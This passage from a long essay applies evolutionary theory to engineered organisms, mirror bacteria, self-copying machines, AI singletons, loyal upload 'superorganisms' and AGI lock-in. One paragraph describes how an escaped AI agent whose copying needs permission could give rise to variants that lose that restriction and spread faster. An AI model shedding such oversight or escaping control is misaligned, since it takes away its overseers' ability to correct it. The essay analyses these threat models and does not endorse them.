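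Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010), in *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, measured how long circuits last in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when nothing selects for keeping them. One circuit, T9002, stopped working in fewer than 20 generations, and the same kind of mutation was responsible each time. The circuit contained two similar stretches of DNA, and cells tended to delete the part between them. When the researchers replaced one stretch with an unrelated sequence that did the same job, the circuit's half-life more than doubled. (A circuit's half-life is the number of generations until the population's output falls by half.)

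If one working cell in a million loses its engineered circuit in each generation, and cells without the circuit leave 20% more descendants, they will make up half the population after about 67 generations, or a day and a half at two generations an hour. If the mutation were a hundred times rarer, this would still take only about 92 generations. At the original mutation rate but with a 2% advantage, it would take about 500. In extreme cases, according to *Measuring the burden of hundreds of BioBricks defines an evolutionary limit*, cells without a working circuit already dominate by the time a single engineered cell has grown into a colony.

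Added genes can put animals at a similar disadvantage. *Early Life-History Consequences of Growth-Hormone Transgenesis in Rainbow Trout* compared young trout that had an added growth-hormone gene with their wild-type siblings. The two groups grew and survived equally well in a hatchery. In artificial streams with little food, the engineered fish died more often and grew less, even when there were no predators.

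However, these organisms were not designed to outcompete wild ones. Their designers chose traits useful to people, and unsurprisingly these traits are a handicap in the wild. The results help predict what would happen after an accidental release, but are much less informative about an organism designed to spread.

### A weakened cell that recovered

Evolution can also repair a poor design. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) studied a bacterium whose designers had cut its genome from 901 genes to 493, leaving little beyond what it needs to live and divide. In direct competition, its fitness was 53% lower than the original bacterium's.

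The researchers then grew both kinds for 2,000 generations, which took 300 days. By the end, the minimal cell's relative fitness was 0.998, where 1 is the fitness of the original, uncut bacterium. It had regained almost all the fitness it had lost, even though nearly all its remaining genes were essential and a mutation in any of them might have killed it. The uncut bacterium had also become fitter, so the minimal cell had caught up only with the uncut bacterium's original fitness.

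The minimal cell and its rival evolved in separate containers. If they had shared one, the minimal cell might not have survived long enough to recover. Growing half as fast, it would fall from half the population to about one cell in a million by the time its rival had doubled 40 times. A badly handicapped organism is therefore unlikely to recover by evolving among healthy competitors. It needs a refuge, such as a laboratory, or a food supply that its competitors can't use.

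### Genes that spread while doing harm

A gene can also spread even though it makes its carriers less likely to survive. In 1999, William Muir and Richard Howard of Purdue University described one way this can happen, which they called the Trojan gene hypothesis. In their model, a growth-hormone gene makes male fish larger, which helps them win more mates, but fewer of the offspring that inherit the gene survive to breed.

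Suppose an engineered gene gives male fish four times as many mates but makes carriers of either sex 30% less likely to reach adulthood. While the gene is rare, male carriers leave 2.8 times as many offspring as other males (4 × 0.7), and female carriers leave 0.7 times as many as other females. The average is 1.75, so the gene spreads. Once every fish has it, no male has a mating advantage, but survival is still 30% lower. If the population was only replacing itself before, 60,000 fish would die out in about 31 more generations. In Muir and Howard's simulation, 60 engineered fish eliminated a population of 60,000 in about 40 generations.

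The result depends on how the fish mate. Muir and Howard based their model on medaka, a small Japanese fish. *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations* reports that paternity tests on 1,138 young carp showed both small and large males had fathered offspring. Carp spawn in groups, so a large male can't easily keep the others away. Fish also usually lay far more eggs than can survive. When some young die early, the rest may have more food, so a 30% loss might reduce the number of adults only slightly.

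Gene drives spread without making their carriers more attractive. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring. A typical drive sits on one chromosome of a pair and cuts the matching place on the other. The cell usually repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to reduce malaria with drives that make female mosquitoes infertile.

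Resistance can evolve because the cell sometimes rejoins the cut ends directly, changing a few letters of DNA. The drive may then no longer recognise its target site. If the altered gene still works, its carriers remain fertile, and their descendants replace the mosquitoes that have the drive. In 2017 Andrew Hammond and colleagues observed this in caged mosquitoes, where the drive became more common for several generations and then declined as resistant mosquitoes replaced its carriers.

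A year later, Kyros Kyrou and colleagues aimed a drive at part of a gene that hardly varies among mosquitoes, probably because almost any change stops it from working. Their caged populations died out within 7 to 11 generations, before resistance had spread. But a cage holds only a few hundred mosquitoes. If one mosquito in a million acquired a working, resistant copy of the gene, a cage of 600 would have less than a 1% chance of producing such a mosquito over ten generations, while a wild population of 100 million would produce about a hundred in every generation.

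### The *Klebsiella planticola* affair

One famous forecast of displacement left out competition. In the 1990s Elaine Ingham, a soil ecologist at Oregon State University, and her student Michael Holmes tested a soil bacterium, *Klebsiella planticola*, that other researchers had engineered to turn crop waste into alcohol. When they added the engineered strain to containers of soil, the wheat in them died.

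In February 2001 Ingham gave evidence for the Green Party to New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification. According to Scoop's *Application to Present Rebuttal Evidence* (2001), she said that the bacterium could kill all land plants and that US authorities had approved field trials with little understanding of the ecological consequences. She reasoned that the unmodified bacterium lives on the roots of every plant anyone has checked, so the engineered one could reach them all.

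The scientists Walter, Berridge and Tribe disputed Ingham's claims in *Evidence in Rebuttal*, a joint statement to the commission. The Green Party then withdrew the central claim. Genetic Literacy Project's *Did you hear the story about the GMO that nearly destroyed the world?* (2025), a strongly partisan account, quotes the party's admission that a paper it had cited didn't exist, that there was no record of field tests being approved, and that the statement about killing all plants went beyond the published research. Ingham apologised for her mistake about the approval.

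The experiment was still a reasonable warning that the engineered strain could harm wheat in the same soil. To destroy the world's plants, the strain would have had to spread from field to field, replace its unmodified relatives there, and keep making enough alcohol to kill roots. The experiment tested none of these conditions because it added the bacteria directly to containers. The presence of the unmodified bacterium on so many roots was a reason to doubt the forecast, because the engineered strain would have met an established competitor almost everywhere. Any mutant that made less alcohol and therefore grew faster would also have had an advantage.

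### How often newcomers displace residents

Invasion biology, the study of species that people have moved to new places, gives a better idea of the odds of displacement. A newcomer can establish itself without displacing its competitors, as the Lotka–Volterra model allows.

In 1996 Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the "tens rule", under which roughly one in ten species introduced into the wild becomes established and roughly one in ten of those becomes a pest, or about 1% overall. The rule's estimate is too low for some groups. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found in 2005 that about half the fish, mammals and birds introduced between Europe and North America became established and about half of those spread, or about 25% of the species introduced.

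Even a successful invader often leaves the residents in place. More than 2,000 foreign plants now grow wild in New Zealand, about as many as its native species. Yet when Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reviewed the evidence in 2008, botanists knew of only three native plants that had died out, though others may still be in slow decline. Invading predators and diseases have done much more damage. The brown tree snake, which reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, eliminated most of the island's native forest birds. The fungus that killed off many amphibian species was also an invader in many places, and it killed amphibians by infecting them rather than competing with them.

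Introduced species sometimes do well because they have left behind the diseases and predators that attacked them at home. Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared 473 European plant species that had spread to the United States with the same species in Europe. On average, 84% fewer kinds of fungus and 24% fewer kinds of virus infected each species in the United States. Engineered organisms don't usually get this advantage, because the viruses and predators that attack their wild relatives can attack them too.

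### Bacteria without natural enemies

Mirror bacteria might be an exception. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and existing life can't evolve into one because too many molecules would have to change at once.

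In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, wrote in *Science* that they couldn't rule out a mirror bacterium invading many ecosystems and fatally infecting a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans (*Confronting risks of mirror life*). They thought that even a less successful one could do irreversible harm. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger wasn't extraordinary, but they wanted research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, to continue. Most of them had initially doubted that the risk was serious. Kate Adamala had worked towards making mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

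The ecological argument begins with death rates. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, name bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, as the most common cause of bacterial death. A phage reproduces by getting a cell to read its genes, and a mirror cell couldn't read them. Amoebas and other single-celled grazers might have trouble finding mirror bacteria or digesting them. Many of the chemical weapons that bacteria use against one another would probably fail as well, because they have to fit a molecule of the right shape. (Vaughn Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Jolien Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, so the two aren't neutral.)

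Food would be harder to find because mirror bacteria couldn't easily use ordinary sugars or most ordinary amino acids, and the mirror versions are rare in nature. But some nutrients are achiral, meaning they are identical to their mirror images. These include glycerol, many fatty acids, and the ammonium, phosphate and sulphate that supply nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur. Cooper and Sweere think there is enough achiral food in soil, fresh water and animal tissue to support slow growth.

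A slow-growing mirror strain could still spread if few enough of its cells die. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay level, while a mirror strain divides only 30% as often. If enemies that can't harm the mirror strain cause 80% of ordinary deaths, it will die at only 20% of the ordinary rate and double in about a week. If those enemies cause only 60% of ordinary deaths, it will die at 40% of the ordinary rate, which is faster than it divides, and eventually disappear.

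Evolution would favour mirror bacteria at first. They would be surrounded by food they could hardly use, so any mutant that used it better would spread. Native grazers would gain little from being able to digest mirror bacteria until mirror bacteria were common. But the minimal cell took 2,000 generations to recover in a protected container, and mirror bacteria could improve in the same way only if they could already survive in the wild.

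### Infection

Mirror bacteria might be more dangerous to animals and plants than to other microbes. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of certain molecules, and mirror molecules have the wrong shapes. To direct an immune response, some cells also have to cut bacterial proteins into pieces and display them, but mirror proteins resist cutting. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small wounds and leaks in the gut. The immune system normally removes them, but mirror bacteria might stay and multiply slowly, even without the toxins that ordinary disease-causing bacteria use.

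Cooper and Sweere compare this with rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system. Two of these disorders kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more than one part of the immune system. But some defences don't depend on chirality, including certain reactive chemicals that immune cells use to kill bacteria. Nobody knows whether those defences would be enough by themselves.

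If the warning is right, mirror bacteria would do much of their damage by causing disease, so they could destroy an ecosystem without being better than natural bacteria at using any resource. This fits the record of invasive species, in which diseases and predators have caused more extinctions than competitors have.

### The objections, and the debate in 2026

Sceptics mainly argue that mirror organisms would struggle to get enough food. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) modelled competing populations and concluded that mirror organisms might face severe limits, because most nutrients wouldn't suit them and established microbes would outcompete them. One reason to expect them to be outcompeted is that ordinary bacteria, which can live on sugar, can also eat glycerol and so could keep it too scarce to support a population with little else to eat. Chemistry World's *Would mirror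 life really threaten our own?* likewise interpreted recent modelling as suggesting that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild.

An ordinary bacterium given mirror nutrients faces the same problem as a mirror bacterium given ordinary ones. Slides published by the US National Academies report that one ordinary species, *Acinetobacter baylyi*, grew very poorly on mirror glucose, with or without mirror amino acids. The slides describe this as an extreme example. The experiment also left out the achiral nutrients on which the warning depends, so a test using the mixture of nutrients that bacteria find in real soil or pond water would be more informative. Cooper and Sweere recommend tests of this general kind, which don't require building a mirror organism.

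The slides also point out that many grazers, such as ciliates, sweep in whatever particles reach them. But some mirror cells might survive inside a ciliate, and researchers would have to find out how many. The slides conclude that the probability of a catastrophe is "likely much lower than has been argued". That may be true, but the 2024 warning gave no probability. Its signatories said that they couldn't rule out the worst case, and a model of food supply can lower the estimated probability of that case without ruling it out.

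Mirror bacteria would also be unusually hard to remove. Cooper and Sweere cite a test in which researchers could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, but ordinary DNA for only a day. Engineered predators might help in small areas, but one that ate only mirror bacteria would usually starve as they became scarce, before it had eaten them all. So even if the tens rule applied and most releases failed, a single success could be permanent. If each release had a 1% chance of success, 100 separate releases would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

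By 2026 international bodies mostly agreed with the warning. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepted that mirror life, though at least a decade away, could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for clear "red lines" well before anyone could make such an organism. In July the United States stopped federal funding for dangerous research on biological agents, and a footnote in the policy covers the creation of mirror organisms, according to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) stated in the same month that governments hadn't yet set out policy responses, which would no longer be quite true of the United States.

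Researchers still disagree about how soon the danger could arise and what to restrict. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are far beyond the reach of present-day science. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that he and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. At a diplomacy meeting in Geneva, most experts estimated that the danger could arise in one to three decades, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). It also notes that public agencies paid for much of the early research, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have been associated with the more recent warnings, though this funding history isn't evidence of how well a mirror bacterium would grow outside the lab.

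### What carries over to machines

The calculation for gene circuits applies to anything that can still be copied after losing a part that slows its copying. The short story in Hintze's language models shrank in this way. Safeguards can also slow copying. Adamala and colleagues warn that mirror bacteria made dependent on a laboratory nutrient could evolve to do without it. Similarly, if an escaped AI agent had to ask permission before each copy, variants that had lost the restriction would spread faster. Software has an advantage over DNA because a computer can check that each copy is exact, but this protects the safeguard only while whoever controls the copying wants to keep it.

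Like wheat, machines with owners don't have to do well in the wild. We can therefore learn something from engineered organisms about machines that spread by themselves, but very little about displacement carried out by owners.

The success rates of invasive species don't carry over either. Those species could already feed and reproduce in the wild before people moved them, which no machine can do. Mirror bacteria are a more useful comparison. They would use most food badly, but might still spread because they would die less often. Natural predators and diseases don't threaten machines. A machine that took ten years to copy itself but lasted for 25 would still double its numbers about every 12 years, if it had the materials. The displacement argument's premise that machines must use resources better than organisms, or tolerate conditions that would kill organisms, is therefore stronger than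 it needs to be.

Native species would also find it harder to adapt to machines than to a gene drive. A mosquito can escape a drive through a small change in its DNA, but no small mutation will let an oak grow under a solar panel. The oak's best protection would be for people to remove the machines. If the machines took 12 years to double in number, people would have decades to do this.

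## Whether exact copying or central control could end evolution

Engineered gene circuits disappear because cells miscopy DNA and selection then favours some of the mistakes. Machines that copied their instructions perfectly would produce no mutants of this kind. Machines under a single authority might still vary, but the authority would decide which versions multiplied. If perfect copying or central control could last for millions of years, evolutionary theory might explain how a machine civilisation began but little about what it later became.

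### How accurate copying has to be

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a message can be before copying errors destroy it. Suppose that a copier gets each letter wrong with probability *u*. A message of *L* letters then comes out perfect with probability

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

Suppose also that the original leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants do. If we ignore the rare mutations that restore it, the original holds its place only if σQ is greater than 1, which means

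L < (ln σ)/u

This limit is called the error threshold. If a message is longer than this, selection still favours the original, but copying errors corrupt it faster than selection can replace it, and eventually only mutants remain.

Some RNA viruses make about one mistake per 10,000 letters. If the original has a tenfold advantage over its mutants, the limit on genome length is about 23,000 letters. With a genome of 10,000 letters, 37% of copies are perfect, and the original still easily outgrows its mutants. With 30,000 letters, only 5% are perfect, too few for a tenfold advantage to make up for. Coronaviruses have about 30,000 letters, but they also have an enzyme that corrects many of the mistakes. The limit depends much more on accuracy than on advantage. Copying ten times more accurately raises it tenfold, while raising the advantage from 10 to 100 only doubles it.

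A computer can improve its accuracy with few resources by storing several copies of a file and taking a majority vote on each bit. The table assumes, for illustration, that one bit in a million is wrong in each stored copy, that the errors are independent, and that σ is again 10.

| Copies compared | Chance that a bit is wrong after the vote | Longest message selection can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 288 kilobytes |
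| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 96 gigabytes |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 29 million gigabytes |

With five copies, a one-gigabyte file would be copied incorrectly about once in 12 million attempts. Real systems use more efficient codes, and can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, to detect errors the code missed. So in practice the error threshold doesn't limit software whose owners want exact copies.

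The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A bug in the vote-counting program or an intruder could damage all five copies in the same way.

### Instructions that no mutant can use

Error correction makes mutants rare. The Foresight Institute proposed a further safeguard for self-copying nanodevices that would make nearly all the remaining mutants sterile. According to *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, each device would carry encrypted instructions, and changing a single bit would scramble the whole decrypted text.

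The proposal needs an encryption method that makes every decrypted bit depend on every encrypted one. Some common methods don't do this, and changing one encrypted bit changes only one bit of the decrypted message. With a suitable method, flipping one bit of an eight-million-bit file would make about four million bits of the decrypted instructions wrong. A device that tried to follow them would build nothing, so almost no small change would leave a working design.

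The safeguard covers only the instructions. A faulty robot arm that builds another faulty arm would bypass it, though Yudkowsky expected such heritable assembly errors to have little effect. A fault in the decrypting machinery could be worse. If a device passed on its instructions unencrypted, and its offspring could read them, later mutations would no longer scramble them. This is very unlikely by chance, but a programmer could do it on purpose.

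Exact copying also doesn't prevent redesign, because anyone with the encryption key can encrypt a new design as easily as the old one. If two firms released machines that copied themselves perfectly, the faster type could still replace the slower. But the winners would then be unable to adapt if conditions changed, like Hintze's language-model lineages that lost their mutations. Other lineages could still evolve, so a rival population whose members redesigned themselves might overtake the winners.

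### Kowald's failing probes

Some people doubt that machines could copy themselves accurately for long enough to need such safeguards. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposed that accumulating errors would stop self-copying space probes. He wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien visitors when even slow spacecraft could cross the galaxy in a few million years.

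Kowald took the idea from research on ageing cells. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are partly made of protein, so inaccurate ribosomes may build even less accurate ones. In mathematical models from the 1970s, if accuracy falls below a critical level, errors multiply until the cell can no longer make working proteins. Above that level, where living cells normally stay, the error rate stabilises.

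In his model of a probe, each generation retains 95% of its parent's function, so after *n* generations the remaining share is

S(n) = 0.95ⁿ

Building a copy takes 500 years at first and longer as function declines. After 45 generations, a probe is down to 10% of full function and can't build another. If the stars are five light-years apart and the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, they cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light-years.

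Digital error correction doesn't answer this argument, because Kowald assumes that the software stays perfect while the cutting, welding and soldering get worse. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) also distinguishes errors in information, which coding theory deals with, from physical errors, which take accurate measurement, feedback and testing to correct.

Physical errors don't have to accumulate either. Nineteenth-century engineers made very flat metal plates without a flat plate to start from, by comparing three plates in pairs and scraping off the high spots. A probe could also check its rulers against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same everywhere. If each generation lost 5% of its function but inspection then made up half the shortfall from the blueprint, function would settle at about 95%, even if the inspectors deteriorated in step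 with everything else. But if the inspectors could make up only 5% of the shortfall at the start and deteriorated in the same way, function would fall below 10% after nearly 190 generations.

Kowald accepts that a probe could copy itself indefinitely but argues that nobody would bother to build one. Inspecting the copies takes time and equipment, distant stars offer little military or scientific benefit, and designers who live for at most a few thousand years want results sooner. The best design for them is therefore a fast probe that copies itself slightly inaccurately and eventually fails.

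This seems plausible for one civilisation, but Kowald's argument needs it to hold for all of them. If one line of probes lost 0.1% of its function per generation instead of 5%, it would last about 2,300 generations and travel 11,500 light-years. Selection would favour that line if its descendants inherited its better blueprint. The model leaves out this possibility by making every probe decline at the same rate.

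Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) raises a problem that better inspection might not solve. Its author suspects that the real limits on such probes are ageing materials and the difficulty of reproducing every industrial process from raw rock. The author asks whether any material could survive a journey of 10,000 years or more, and whether anyone has drawn up a complete process for turning asteroid iron into finished machine parts. Perfect instructions would not help a probe whose insulation had crumbled on the way.

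### One authority at the top

If copying errors stopped but redesign continued, ending harmful competition would take some form of control. Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a single top-level authority that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI.

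A singleton could change what competition rewards without forbidding competition. In the example of the two groups of minds, the first group's wealth grows by 5% a year and the second's by 4.5%, because only the second spends anything on fun. A 10% tax on the first group's returns would cut its growth to 4.5% and remove its advantage. Variation, inheritance and selection would all continue, but the singleton would set the terms, making this controlled selection on the largest possible scale. Bostrom's future without consciousness or play would then come about only if the singleton allowed it or failed to notice it.

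The same power would make a bad singleton very hard to remove, since it would have no rivals. A singleton could also change from within. If its departments competed for budgets, those best at winning funding might grow at the expense of those best at their jobs, and the singleton would need somebody to notice this.

Distance makes control harder still. An order to a colony 1,000 light-years away takes at least 1,000 years to arrive, and a reply takes at least another 1,000. To govern such a colony, an authority would have to build its policies into the colonists before they left. It would also have to come to power before anyone else's colonists had travelled out of reach.

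### Copies that share one set of values

Colonists who all wanted the same thing would need much less supervision. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition among uploads would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. His talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extended the idea to intelligent programs in general and compared the groups to social insects.

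A group of software copies loses unusually little when its members sacrifice themselves. Suppose a firm needs a thousand software copies of an engineer for one day. The firm pays for one day of computing per copy if the copies accept deletion that evening, but about 4.65 days if each insists on another year of life at a hundredth of normal speed. Groups that accept deletion could charge less and win most of the work.

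Such a group could start each day's workers from the same saved version. Whatever a worker learned, including any doubts about the arrangement, would be lost unless the group saved it. The saved version would work rather like an animal's eggs and sperm, and the workers like the rest of its body. By Godfrey-Smith's standards, the workers would be a much less Darwinian population than ordinary employees, and the group as a whole might become the evolutionary individual.

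Selection among superorganisms would continue unless one of them defeated or absorbed the rest. Shulman thought the superorganisms' capacities and internal coordination could make it easier to override human values, but could also help solve global coordination problems. A group that could trust all its members might keep a treaty that a human government would break when its leader changed.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson treated the paper as support for a larger claim he had debated with Yudkowsky, that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. Going from loyal copies to a single ruler is a large step. Shared values reduce conflicts of interest, but a million copies would still have to work out how to run an economy. Copies with identical values can also disagree about facts, especially if they work in different places, and an argument or software fault that corrupts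 one copy may corrupt them all.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an institution run by advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly and, with high probability, pursue them competently for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They claimed that this outcome, which they called lock-in, would be feasible, but not that anyone would choose it.

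Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. An AI institution could avoid this as follows:

1. It stores its goals digitally, with many copies and error correction, so that they don't degrade.
2. It also stores minds that understand the goals, because a written constitution can't anticipate every case.
3. When it faces a difficult decision, it runs a stored mind, explains the situation and asks for a judgement.
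4. It checks working AI systems against the stored ones and replaces any that have drifted.
5. It keeps enough military and economic power that no rebel or rival can overthrow it.

Storing minds partly answers the objection that exactly copied words can change their meaning. But a mind stored a million years ago would have to learn about an unfamiliar world before it could judge anything, and whoever chose its lessons could influence its judgement. Landry and Ellen would also deny that any controller could track all of its own machinery's effects on the world.

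An institution would have to be extremely reliable to last a million years. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse per century, it would have about a 0.005% chance of surviving that long. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to average no more than about 1 in 95,000 per century. No human institution is old enough to show that a risk that low is possible. An AI institution might reduce its risk of collapse as it learned, but the risk would still be high in its first few centuries.

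Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He could then link only to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller account. That account makes the mechanism much clearer, but it's still an argument about technology that nobody has built.

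### Hanson's frontier

Even a very stable institution could lose importance if others expanded faster. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes how this might happen to civilisations spreading between stars. Colonists arrive at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards stars further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so the first to arrive takes it.

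Hanson assumed that colonists vary, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that expansion has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and suppose that one in *A* survives the journey. The colony then has

G = N/A

daughter colonies at the next stop. If *G* is greater than 1 at the front, some colonists can give up part of that growth to go faster, by leaving earlier or flying further. Their descendants pull ahead. The process stops only when no faster strategy can sustain itself, at which point *G* equals 1 and each colony at the front leaves, on average, one successor.

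A small delay at each stop is enough to leave colonists too far behind to compete. Suppose seeds fly 100 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 200 years, and colonies then spend 100 years preparing the next launch. They advance at an average of a third of the speed of light. If another civilisation spends ten extra years at each stop on art, after a million years it will be about 10,750 light-years behind, or more than a hundred stops.

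At the front, colonies do best by putting almost all their resources into getting seeds through. If only one seed in a trillion survives, shielding that halves the risk per light-year raises survival to one in a million, and halving the risk again raises it to one in a thousand. The first improvement could therefore be worthwhile even if it took up to a million times as many resources per seed. The "burning" in Hanson's title refers to colonists using up whatever they find to reach the next place first, because whatever they save is useless to them once they have fallen behind.

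In the model, few colonists remain far behind the front, and those who do are in a hurry to leave, so the wave could pass through and leave systems like ours untouched amid large unused resources. In some cases it is better not to launch until growth at home has slowed. Hanson took this to suggest that colonists selected in this way would not leave our solar system while its economic growth was still speeding up.

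He said that other assumptions were also reasonable. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Biologists can predict so much from selection because animals compete with little coordination beyond the tribe. A singleton that formed before the first launch could prevent the race, or at least prevent one among its own colonists.

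### Expansion for any purpose

Carl Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have given a different answer, which requires no singleton. Patient colonists have a reason to expand regardless of what they value. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people needs stars, and so does someone who wants to fill it with monuments. Both can do best by expanding as fast as possible first and using the stars for their own purposes later. Selection for speed would then favour patience but no particular final goal.

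If happy-life builders and monument builders launch equally good seeds at the same time, the selection term of the Price equation is zero for their final goals, so even strong selection can leave their shares unchanged.

Shulman compared a civilisation that wants good lives with one that wants only to spread. The first has to carry extra instructions for what its machines should do once colonisation ends. These might add a billionth to the data on board, which is itself only a small part of a probe's mass. If they slowed travel by one part in a trillion, the civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. Even that lag would eventually matter if time and space were endless, but the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the competition for them will end. Once no unclaimed galaxy remains within reach, using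 resources to travel faster achieves nothing, and patient colonists can stop.

Hanson agreed that patient colonists could compete in this way, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that building patience into a machine is a different problem from finding a person who has it. Error correction also makes a machine less likely to lose its purpose on the way, so this argument relies on nearly exact copying for the whole journey.

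It doesn't protect every kind of value. The colonists who spent ten years on art at each stop still lose, and so does anyone who cares mainly about the happiness of people alive now. Selection could also be neutral between goals for the end of the race and still strongly disfavour moral restraint during it. A civilisation that refuses to create miserable workers or destroy inhabited planets might lose if its competitors gain speed by doing these things.

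The argument also depends on defence being easier than attack. If neighbours can seize a star system whenever its owners put their resources to other uses, the owners will have to keep building weapons after the race is over. Owners who need only a few defenders to hold a system against anyone can use the rest of their resources as they like.

### Selection among a handful of survivors

By then there might be only a few very large and long-lived competitors. Selection is weaker in small populations because luck matters more. Suppose one of ten equally large civilisations has a trait that helps it leave 5% more successors. The usual formula from population genetics gives its descendants about a 15% chance of eventually replacing all the others, compared with 10% if the trait made no difference. Among 10,000 competitors, the same advantage would raise the chance from 0.01% to 9.5%.

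Long lives further reduce the effect of selection. Yudkowsky suggests in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that nanodevices that had consumed the Earth might not replace even one full generation before the Sun died. If nine of ten ancient civilisations failed, their failure would supply only about 3.3 bits of information about what works.

As with other selection by persistence, any complex new abilities would have to come from the survivors' own engineers or from selection among the parts inside each civilisation. A singleton might run billions of such selection trials a day, and Darwin's theory would then describe this internal research better than it describes the singleton's own history.

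### What could count as evidence

Engineers could test Kowald's claim with two lines of machine tools that make the main parts of their own replacements for many generations. One line could recalibrate against atomic standards, while each generation of the other could calibrate only against its parent. If accuracy declined in both, poor measurement could not be the only cause. Ageing parts in a vacuum under radiation would help assess the metallurgist's doubts, though nobody can run a 10,000-year test, and an accelerated one may miss slow kinds of damage.

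AI developers could test the less ambitious parts of lock-in now. They could give a group of AI agents fixed goals and years of changing work, restore some from saved versions every week, and let the others keep their memories. If the restored agents judged difficult cases consistently while the others drifted, that would support the idea of using stored minds as a standard. The experiment would not test whether lock-in could survive a rebellion or a war.

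Researchers could test whether selection for expansion is neutral between values by simulating a frontier with agents that differ in both patience and final goals, then calculating the covariance of each trait with the number of descendants. If Shulman and Christiano are right, the covariance should be positive for patience and roughly zero for goals that matter only at the end. Adding unreliable copying or easy conquest to the simulation would show how quickly that result stops holding.

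Astronomy could provide the most direct evidence, but it can't yet distinguish between the theories. NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no probe at Vesta or Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, and most of the solar system remains unsearched. Finding nothing is consistent with probes that fail, materials that crumble, or the absence of other civilisations. Hanson's model also allows for finding nothing nearby, but it predicts a wall of colonisation at some distance, a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth, and debris or exhaust from passing seeds. Finding all three together would be strong evidence that selection had shaped a civilisation on the scale of a galaxy.
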